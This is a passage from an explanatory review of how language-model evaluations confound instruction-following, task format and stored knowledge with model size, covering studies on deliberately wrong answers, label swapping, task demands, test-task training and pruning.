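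In these experiments, larger models usually follow the altered instruction more often, sometimes when they answer the ordinary question no better than smaller ones. The cause is less clear, because transforming an answer can require skills that answering the question does not, and post-training can matter as much as size.

### Choosing a wrong answer on purpose

Farajidizaji and Raina used this design in July 2026 to test five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They chose three tasks and three datasets for each:

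| Task | Ordinary instruction | Altered instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option |
| Sentiment | Say whether a text is positive or negative | Give the opposite label |
| Arithmetic | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

The researchers wrote three wordings of each instruction and averaged the results. For multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, their program compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers, so a model could not lose marks for bad formatting. For arithmetic, the model wrote a reply and the program took the last number in it as the answer.

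Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate (IFFR):

IFFR = questions with the correct original answer under both instructions / questions with the correct answer under the ordinary instruction

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the ordinary instruction. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the right one on 60 of those 80, so its IFFR is 75%. The measure leaves out the other 20 questions because the model may not have known which option to avoid.

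The table gives the IFFR in percent, so lower is better:

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
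| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, the failure rate fell from about 96% to 4% while ordinary accuracy rose from 70% to 95%. Multi-class Sentiment separates the two abilities better, because the failure rate fell by 93 points while ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 90%. The smallest and largest models would have scored nearly the same on an ordinary sentiment test.

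### What a low failure rate can mean

Random choice among four options would give an IFFR of 25%, and the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on RACE-Middle was 25.1%. The model may have followed the instruction on three-quarters of the questions and ignored it on the rest, or it may have picked at random every time. The largest model's multiple-choice rates were all below 5%, too low for random choice.

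With only two sentiment labels, random choice gives a rate of 50%. The 9-billion-parameter model scored close to that on Rotten Tomatoes and FinancialPhraseBank. On FinancialPhraseBank, though, the spread between wordings rules out random choice. The rates for the three wordings had a mean of 57.3% and a standard deviation of 47.5 points, which is possible only if one was below 7% and the other two were above 65%. The model followed one wording almost every time and usually failed to follow the other two, so its average rate doesn't describe how it responded to any of them.

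The arithmetic task has a different weakness, because any number other than the original answer counts as following the instruction. If the correct answer is 12 and the model replies "23" when told to double it, the reply still counts as a success under IFFR. This may be why the 2-billion-parameter model failed on only 22% to 24% of the arithmetic questions but on 84% to 98% of the others. Counting only replies that equal twice the answer would show how much of the difference comes from calculation errors.

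Recording more than two outcomes would be another improvement. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tells models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and has a grading model sort the replies into four groups: refusals, wrong answers that hint at the correct answer, correct answers, and plainly wrong answers. IFFR would count a refusal as a success if the program found no correct answer in it.

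Lucky guesses can also make a small model seem better at following instructions. On OpenBookQA, the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 57% under the ordinary instruction. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, about 14 of those points were luck. If it then ignored the altered instruction completely and guessed afresh, its IFFR would be only 82%, compared with 91% for the 2-billion-parameter model under the same assumptions. Luck could therefore explain about 9 points of the 13-point rise between those sizes. Fresh guessing cannot fully explain the results, however, because the smallest model's IFFR on RACE-Middle was above the 89% that the same reasoning allows, so the model must have repeated many of its guesses there.

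### Whether the models faced the same questions

Each model's IFFR covers only the questions that the model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction, so the set of questions differs between models. On RACE-Middle, about 1,007 of the 1,436 questions qualified for the smallest model and 1,364 for the largest. The extra questions are probably harder, and a model's confidence in an answer may affect how likely it is to avoid that answer.

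This cannot explain the fall on RACE-Middle. The accuracies of the smallest and largest models imply that both answered at least 935 of the same questions correctly. The largest model gave the right option against instructions on only about 57 of its qualifying questions. Even if all 57 were among those 935, its failure rate on the shared questions would be 6%. By the same reasoning, the smallest model's rate would be at least 95%.

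On MultiArith, the choice of questions matters much more. Only about 16 of the 180 problems qualified at 0.8 billion parameters and about 11 at 2 billion, so one problem changes the rate by 6 to 9 points. The rate at which the model failed to change its answer rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion, based on about 141 and 175 problems. Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the largest model sometimes reverts to the familiar task. But its failures came to only about 31 problems, and at least 34 of its qualifying problems were ones that the 9-billion-parameter model had got wrong. All the failures could be among those 34, in which case the larger model would have done better on the problems that qualified for both models.

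A fairer comparison would use only questions that every model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction. On MultiArith, this would leave at least 135 problems for the two largest models, enough to check whether the rise is real, but at most about 11 for all five models. Multi-class Sentiment would work far better, since at least 1,550 of its 3,276 texts would remain. However, the shared questions would be mostly easy, so the results might not apply to hard questions.

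### Size or training

All five models come from one family, and other results show that training can strongly affect whether a model gives wrong answers on purpose. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with the habits developers usually train into models, such as writing code without comments. One group of questions asks for deliberately incorrect answers. Two sizes of Qwen3 got these scores on the English questions:

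| Model | Standard version | Version trained to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 14.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.9% | 58.4% |

Making the model almost eight times larger added 7.5 points in the standard versions and 1 point in the thinking versions. Switching to a thinking version added 43 points for the smaller model and 37 for the larger one, but the thinking versions also had different post-training, so the gain may not come from thinking alone. In Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment, the largest Qwen3.5 model avoided the right option almost every time with thinking switched off, although it had about a ninth as many parameters as Qwen3 235B. The tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat the IFFR curve as a general law of size.

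A model's response to an instruction can also vary with the subject of the question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), putting Gemma 3 27B in an "opposite day" conversation cut its accuracy from 99.0% to 11.8% on general factual questions, but only from 86.4% to 45.5% on questions about consciousness. An average over both subjects would depend on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

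### Swapping the labels

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used a version of this design in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. They changed the words that models had to use as labels. A model might have to label a positive film review "positive", "negative" or an arbitrary word such as "foo". The arbitrary labels test whether a model can adopt a new rule that does not contradict an old one.

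They tested four groups of models on nine classification datasets. Larger models usually did better with natural and arbitrary labels. With swapped labels, scores rose with size in the GPT and Vicuna models, fell in OPT-IML, and fell then rose in Flan-T5. For Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, these scores were well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that these models often kept using the natural labels.

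GPT-4 averaged close to 50% when the original label names were swapped, but it was not guessing. As with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the near-chance average combined very different results on different parts of the test. Swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 5 points on one set of film reviews, but by 99 points on SICK, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On SICK, GPT-4 must therefore have given the ordinary label almost every time. Asking it to reason step by step raised its average above chance, but the average was still 24 points below its score with natural labels.

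Swapping the labels in worked examples, without stating the new rule, is a less clear test of instruction-following. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with examples that labelled positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive. With eight such examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label for 47% of film reviews and the swapped label for 53%. The written instruction was still to classify the sentiment, so either answer followed part of the prompt.

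Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the ordinary meaning of a label, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, and no answer can match both. The model's 53% agreement with the swapped labels is the informative result.

### Transformations that a program can check

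In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of instructions with multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. The instructions included printing the correct option in capitals, reversing its letters, adding one if it was a number, and sorting the incorrect options. Models could reason before answering but had to give the exact transformed answer.

The table shows each model's accuracy when it only had to give the letter of the correct option, and its average accuracy across the added instructions. The last column divides the second score by the first to estimate roughly how often a model followed the instruction when it could answer the question.

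| Model | Letter only | With an added instruction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 28% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79% | 41% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 43% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 17% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 37% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 46% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 51% | 0.63 |

Qwen2.5 14B and 32B differed by 4 points on the plain questions and by 13 when an instruction was added. If they carried out instructions equally often, the gap should have shrunk. The gap between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters also grew, from 4 points to 9. But Qwen2.5 32B matched Llama 3.1 70B on the plain questions and beat it with added instructions, despite having less than half as many parameters. The advantage of size is therefore clearer within families than between them.

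The scores mix failure to follow an instruction with inability to carry it out. A model that tries to reverse a word may get the letters in the wrong order, especially since it reads text in tokens rather than letters. KCIF marks this as wrong, whereas IFFR gives full credit for a failed attempt at doubling. The benefit of size also depended on the transformation. Qwen2.5 72B scored about 50% on formatting the answer, compared with 39% for the 32B model, but about 56% on adding one to a number, compared with 62%.

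Murthy and colleagues partly separate the causes by predicting what each kind of mistake should look like. Suppose the correct option is "Paris", a wrong option is "Rome", and the instruction is to print the answer backwards. The reply "emoR" indicates a knowledge error, because the model reversed the wrong city. "Paris" indicates an instruction error, and "Rome" indicates both. This method classified about 80% of the wrong answers without a human or another model as judge. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made both kinds of error less often. The cause of failure is least clear for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, because the method could not classify its replies to nearly half of the text-manipulation prompts.

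Other instructions did not apply to the answer, such as adding one when the answer contained no number. The correct response was to leave the answer unchanged, yet accuracy typically fell by 5% to 20%, even in the largest models.

### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Even the choice of labels can change how large an advantage size appears to give. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same multiple-choice questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4, or I to IV. The prompt told the model to reply with only the label, and any other reply scored zero. These are some of the results on MMLU:

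| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 5.5% | 37.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 13.1% | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 80.0% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3B | 55.9% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 80.6% | 8.4% |

Qwen's 3B and 72B models differ by 67 points when the labels are letters and by 21 when they are numbers. Llama's 3B model beats the 70B model by 8 points with letters but trails it by 23 with numbers. The facts needed to answer are the same in every column, so most of these changes must come from how the models use the labels.

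Lim and Lim confirmed this by counting valid labels separately from correct answers on the harder MMLU-Pro. Qwen 3B gave a valid label 7% of the time when asked for letters and almost 100% of the time when asked for numbers. Many models replied with a number when the prompt asked for a letter or a Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, 13 models gave valid replies more than 80% of the time, up from 7.

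They also removed any advantage from knowledge by deleting the text of the options and keeping only the question and the labels. A model that always replied with a valid label should score about 25% by chance on this test. The models averaged 23% with numbers, 14% with letters and 13% with Roman numerals. Qwen 3B scored 7% with letters and Qwen 7B scored 23%, so the difference between those two sizes persisted when neither could know the answer. In the Llama family, however, the 1B model scored 25% and the 8B model scored 7%.

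To save memory, the experiment used models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so the exact figures may not hold for the uncompressed models. The largest models were also tested on only about 5% of the questions, but about 700 MMLU questions are enough to show that the 33-point difference between letters and numbers in Llama 3.1 70B is not due to chance.

### Scoring form and content separately

Researchers can also score each reply twice, once for whether it is the requested type of answer and once for whether it is correct. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, did this to check that models could follow an instruction before studying how they represent it internally. In one pair of tasks, they named an animal and asked either for its typical colour or whether it could fly. Their "instructional accuracy" counts any answer of the requested type. If the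 model is asked whether an eagle can fly, "no" counts even though it is wrong, but "brown", which would be a good answer to the colour question, does not. The second score counts only exact matches with the correct answer.

*ReFormBench* (2026) goes further by grading three features of the format separately and giving no points for content. This distinguishes a reply with one small formatting mistake from one that ignores every request, but showing what a model knows requires a separate test of correctness.

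The two scores can move in opposite directions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that longer reasoning and training aimed at reasoning often made models less likely to obey users' constraints while solving mathematics problems. In *Inverse IFEval*, by contrast, the thinking models were better at giving wrong answers on purpose. Thinking may help a model override a habit but also make it more likely to lose track of a constraint, although neither study tests this explanation.

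A model can score higher by failing to follow an instruction. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, 43% of replies ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of these long replies contained reasoning. On the harder set, MATH-500, 38.0% of the long replies were correct. When the researchers started the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, accuracy on the same questions was 17.7%.

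The ordinary half of the paired design is harder to interpret because accuracy there may already depend on whether a model obeys the ordinary instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina's arithmetic prompts also told models not to explain. A model that wrote out its working anyway would have had a better chance of both solving the problem and doubling the answer. Farajidizaji and Raina had switched off the models' thinking mode, but Ariel and colleagues found that this does not stop models from reasoning in their replies.

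Larger models were not consistently better at keeping their answers short or using the required format. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave long replies 41% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter one 27%, while a 675-billion-parameter Mistral model never did. On the same benchmark, a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model left out the requested box around the answer in 81% of its direct replies. A strict grader would have marked all of these replies wrong, so Ariel and colleagues also used a program that accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters agreed with this program on 98.1% of a sample of 215 answers that it had accepted and the strict grader had rejected.

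These choices affect conclusions about size. Researchers often report that reasoning in writing before answering, known as chain-of-thought, helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models, comparing chain-of-thought first with answers the models had been told to keep short, and then with answers the researchers had cut short themselves. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven series under the first comparison but in only four under the second. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the count rose from six to eight.

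## Experiments that make the test easier to take or train every model for it

Researchers can make a test depend less on instruction-following, so that scores depend mainly on the ability they want to study. They can simplify the test, for instance by reading a model's probabilities instead of asking it a question, or train every model on the test's format before comparing them. Both approaches can greatly change how much size seems to matter, but they can also change what the test measures.

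### Task demands and the demand gap

A child can fail a test because of difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, which psychologists call task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank applied the idea to language models and stress that lowering task demands is different from setting easier problems. Turning sums into word problems adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

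The demand gap is the difference between a model's results on low-demand and high-demand versions of the same test. Hu and Frank predicted that smaller models would have larger demand gaps. In the earlier example, the small model knows 60% of the answers but scores 30%, and the large one knows 80% and scores 76%. On a test that needed no instruction-following, they would score 60% and 80%, so their demand gaps are 30 points and 4 points. The difference between the two models' scores would fall from 46 points to 20.

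For tests marked right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds:

demand gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers on the low-demand version and p₂ the share on the high-demand version. On this scale, a rise from 80% to 90% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 69%, so a large model's gap does not look small just because its scores are close to 100%. The gaps in the example are 1.25 and 0.23.

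Hu and Frank then fitted a regression that predicts correct answers from model size, test method and the product of the two, allowing for differences between model families. The coefficient on the product, called the size-by-method interaction, measures how much the demand gap changes as models grow.

### Four abilities in 13 base models

The 13 base models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and came from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For two abilities, Hu and Frank compared free answers with forced choice, which uses only the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of answers. For the other two, they compared asking the model questions about language with directly measuring the probability it gave to the text itself.

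| Ability | Low-demand version | High-demand version | Size-by-method interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (continuing a pattern of digits) | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Write the missing digits | p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | Compare the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers | Write the answer | Not significant |
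| Word prediction (the last word of a passage) | Read the word's probability after the passage | Read its probability after a prompt that asks for the next word | p = 0.005 |
| Grammar (telling a correct sentence from an incorrect one) | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct | p = 0.046 |

In the three tests with a significant interaction, the demand gap shrank as models grew. The evidence is strongest for word prediction and weakest for grammar. In analogical reasoning, guessing may account for part of the gap. A model that cannot detect the pattern will sometimes prefer the correct option by chance but will almost never generate the correct digits, so it can show a large demand gap without any hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% accuracy under both methods.

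The reflective-reasoning problems show how forced choice can mislead. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred other, unusual answers, which the forced choice left out. They could therefore score well without solving the problem. Larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer, and their scores were not generally higher.

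The demand gap also stayed roughly flat across model sizes in Pythia. On the grammar test, it was flat in both Pythia and OLMo, whose models scored close to chance when asked which sentence was correct. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia may differ because its models were trained on 207 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as most of the others.

Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo 7B, all with the same number of parameters. The demand gap shrank as training went on, both in analogical reasoning (p = 0.008) and in word prediction (p < 0.0001). Training as well as size therefore helps a model handle task demands. They did not repeat the other two tests, because even the fully trained model did badly on the high-demand versions. They used a single wording for each question about language, and none of their models had instruction tuning, so the gaps in tuned models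 could be smaller.

### Following objects through a story

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used the same contrast to test whether models keep track of where things are. In one story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. For the low-demand version, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations, one in which Emma later takes the wallet from the box and one in which she takes it from the bag. For the high-demand version, they asked where the object was and told the model to reply with a single word and no explanation.

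By the probability method, accuracy in the Pythia base models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model already matched people, who averaged 79.3% when choosing between two options under time pressure. When asked directly, base models did no better than chance. Since only the first score rose, the demand gap in Pythia must have widened with size. A gap can start to shrink only once models can make some use of the question.

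Instruction tuning raised the OLMo 2 models' scores on direct questions by up to 52.4 points, and larger models gained more. It did not improve their scores under the probability method, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The tuning seems to have taught the models to answer the question rather than to track objects better.

The comparison with people probably makes the small models look better than they are, because some of the wrong continuations were easy to reject. In one of the simplest stories, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the wrong continuation has her taking it out of a drawer that the story never mentioned. A model could get this right by preferring a word already in the story. Some published examples of more complex stories have the same weakness. Drożdż and Heilbron found that replacing the objects with nonsense words barely changed accuracy,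 but this only rules out learned associations between particular objects and places as an explanation.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about a test in training "training on the test task". One example is adding multiple-choice questions to the pre-training text. Unlike leakage, this does not require the model to see the test's own questions, and they regard it as legitimate. Some developers do it very directly. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pre-training documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples.

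Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, using this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the amount of computation used in pre-training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the threshold below which models only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

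The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the difference between them fell to about half a point on both tests, which is indistinguishable from zero. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, which gave the copies a similar lead over the originals. Training both further removed that lead.

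The same preparation changed how model families compared. Without it, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computation, and every Pythia model scored at chance. With it, all three families followed similar trends. A researcher who tested only unprepared Pythia models would have concluded that size made no difference, because the test format obscured the larger models' advantage. Across all 56 models, the preparation changed a model's MMLU ranking by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

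### The same questions in two formats

To find out what the newer models were better at, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the same questions in two formats. In the "cloze" format, the program compares the probabilities of the possible answers as continuations of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format and MMLU uses multiple choice. The table shows the size of the difference between newer and older models at equal computation, in percentage points:

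| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and there the newer models were ahead. Both formats test the same facts, so the newer models' lead came mainly from being better at multiple choice. This also counts against leaked test questions as the main explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in the cloze format too.

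Preparing models for the test also lowered the size at which an ability seems to appear. Older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until pre-training reached about 10²² operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used for Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after it. Some researchers attribute such thresholds to all-or-nothing scoring, but the threshold on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched to a score based on probabilities. Much of the apparent jump in ability therefore reflected how well models could handle multiple-choice questions.

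### What the extra training may teach

The adjustment is fair only if the extra training makes every model equally familiar with the task and teaches little else. This is plausible for MMLU, because the training questions came from other tests and the cloze results also support it. It is less plausible for GSM8K, because 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach mathematics. If they do, equal scores after the training would not show that the models were equally good at mathematics before it.

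The training data also has to match the test closely. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, fine-tuning mainly on four-option questions only cut the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

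Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format, then have the model answer the test questions many times and reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer. The choice of example changed the MATH500 score by less than a point. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after this preparation. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

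Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. Their method may instead have improved the base model's reasoning, since it uses reinforcement learning, as developers did to produce several of the versions the base model caught up with. Models did almost as well on questions kept out of the preparation, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains, but either of the other explanations could still be right.

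### When the format handicaps larger models

A test format can also put larger models at a disadvantage. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Larger models did better on 715 of the problems, and smaller ones did better on 115. Hakim suspected that the larger models were making mistakes because they wrote too much, so he reran those 115 problems on three small and four large models, asking for short replies, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics.

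| Instruction | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short reply | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

On GSM8K, the small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7, and on the science questions from MMLU they went from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9. These reversals are based on only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim also chose all 115 problems because small models had done better on them. Some of the large models' errors would have been due to chance, so almost any change of prompt would probably have narrowed the gap. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the small models' scores should then have dropped by more than 3 points.

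It is also unclear whether brevity caused the improvement. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt did not specify an answer format, while the short version called for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The grading program marked a reply wrong if it could not find an answer, so a large model that knew the answer but wrote it out in prose could have lost the mark under the ordinary prompt only. Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but misreadings may be more common on problems chosen because large models failed them. Asking for a letter without limiting the length would separate the two explanations.

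The small models' lead did not shrink on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hakim suggests that these questions need longer reasoning. But the ordinary BoolQ prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the "short" version also asked for a reason, so the BoolQ comparison did not test brevity. The group sizes are also uncertain, since the paper reports eleven models with at least 70 billion parameters but its table lists only four. Overall, the results make it plausible that an ordinary prompt can hide what a large model knows, but are weak evidence about how often this happens.

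### Whether an easier test measures the same ability

Lowering a task demand may change the ability being measured, because recognising a correct answer differs from producing one, and finding a sentence probable differs from judging it correct. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested grammar in 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities of sentences, and larger ones scored higher when the researchers asked them directly. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge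 a model uses to answer questions about language is real but distinct from the knowledge it uses to produce language.

Reading a model's probabilities can also make a test harder. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Small models did better when scored by probabilities, but Gemma 4 31B scored up to 95.3% when asked to choose between two sentences, far above its score by probabilities.

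Pasternak suggests that models rarely put a word in capitals or bold type unless asked, which makes the probabilities of such sentences a poor guide to ability. Replacing the usual marks with random symbols reduced accuracy more under the probability method than when models chose between sentences. Choosing was significantly better in twelve comparisons with the random symbols, up from five with the usual marks. Some abilities can't be measured with probabilities at all. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of whether "he" refers to John or Bill, where the word and its probability are the same either way.

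Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer task demands is purer rather than more lenient, and that researchers should choose a method that suits the claim they want to make. The argument is good when the low-demand version still requires the ability being tested. It applies well to predicting the last word of a passage, which is what base models learn to do, but badly to the reflective-reasoning problems, because a small model could pass the low-demand version without solving them.

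Someone choosing a model to use as it is should rely on the prompted score, because an ability that the model cannot show when prompted is of little use to them. But a low prompted score is not enough to show that small models lack an ability, or that it first appears at a certain size. It can also mislead a developer who plans to fine-tune the model. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out, a base model's score before such training may not predict its score afterwards.

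## Experiments that supply, contradict or remove knowledge

Researchers can also try to equalise the knowledge available to models without changing their ability to follow a prompt. They can put the necessary facts in the prompt, put false facts there to test whether a model relies on the prompt or its stored knowledge, or keep a subject out of the training text. Supplying the facts usually shrinks a large model's lead, which suggests that stored knowledge accounts for much of it. When the prompt contradicts the facts, larger models follow it more than smaller ones in some experiments and less in others. All three methods depend on instruction-following staying the same, and several experiments show that it may not.

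### Recall and reading measured separately

A model has to answer a closed-book question from its weights alone, whereas an open-book question comes with a text that contains the answer. If a large model outperforms a small one mainly because it has stored more facts, its lead should shrink on open-book questions.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, score recall and use of a text separately. The recall part has 2,104 short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. In another part, models write longer answers based on a supplied document, and other models judge whether the document supports them. A third part lets models use a search tool. The table shows accuracy in percent for three pairs of models:

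| Model | Recall | Search tool | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 | 43.1 |

The first model in each pair leads by about 33 to 43 points on recall, but by only 4 to 10 with a search tool and 4 to 12 with a supplied document. The second model is probably smaller, although the companies have not published the sizes. The parts also contain different questions, so the difference between two leads doesn't measure how much knowledge affects the score. Cheng and colleagues kept only recall questions that a set of open models found hard, and selecting the questions differently could have produced a smaller gap.

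A model that recalls more facts can also be worse at using a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on recall and 36.2% with a supplied document, while GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on recall and 58.3% with a document. Post-training is a likely reason, since there is no obvious reason why knowing more facts would make a model worse at keeping to a document.

### Deleting weights from a trained model

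In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) made models smaller by pruning them, which means deleting some of the weights after training. A pruned model has the same training data as the original, so any loss of ability cannot come from a difference in data. They pruned two OPT models from Meta, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, and two LLaMA models, with 13 and 33 billion. For each layer, a program called SparseGPT deleted the weights that mattered least to the layer's output on a small sample of text, then adjusted the remaining weights to compensate. The models received no further training.

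Jin and colleagues chose tasks that range from pure recall to pure use of the prompt. The last column shows how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5%:

| Task | What the model must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | Recall the answer | 30% (TriviaQA), 40% (WebQuestions) |
| Open-book questions | Find the answer in a passage, or recall it | 50% (TriviaQA), 60% (NaturalQuestions) |
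| Contradicting text | Give the false answer stated in a passage | 70% (DisentQA) |
| Learning a function | Work out a rule from 32 examples and apply it | 60% for two kinds of rule, 70% for a third |

The 5% is a relative loss. If the four models averaged 60% before pruning, the limit is the highest level of pruning at which they still averaged 57%.

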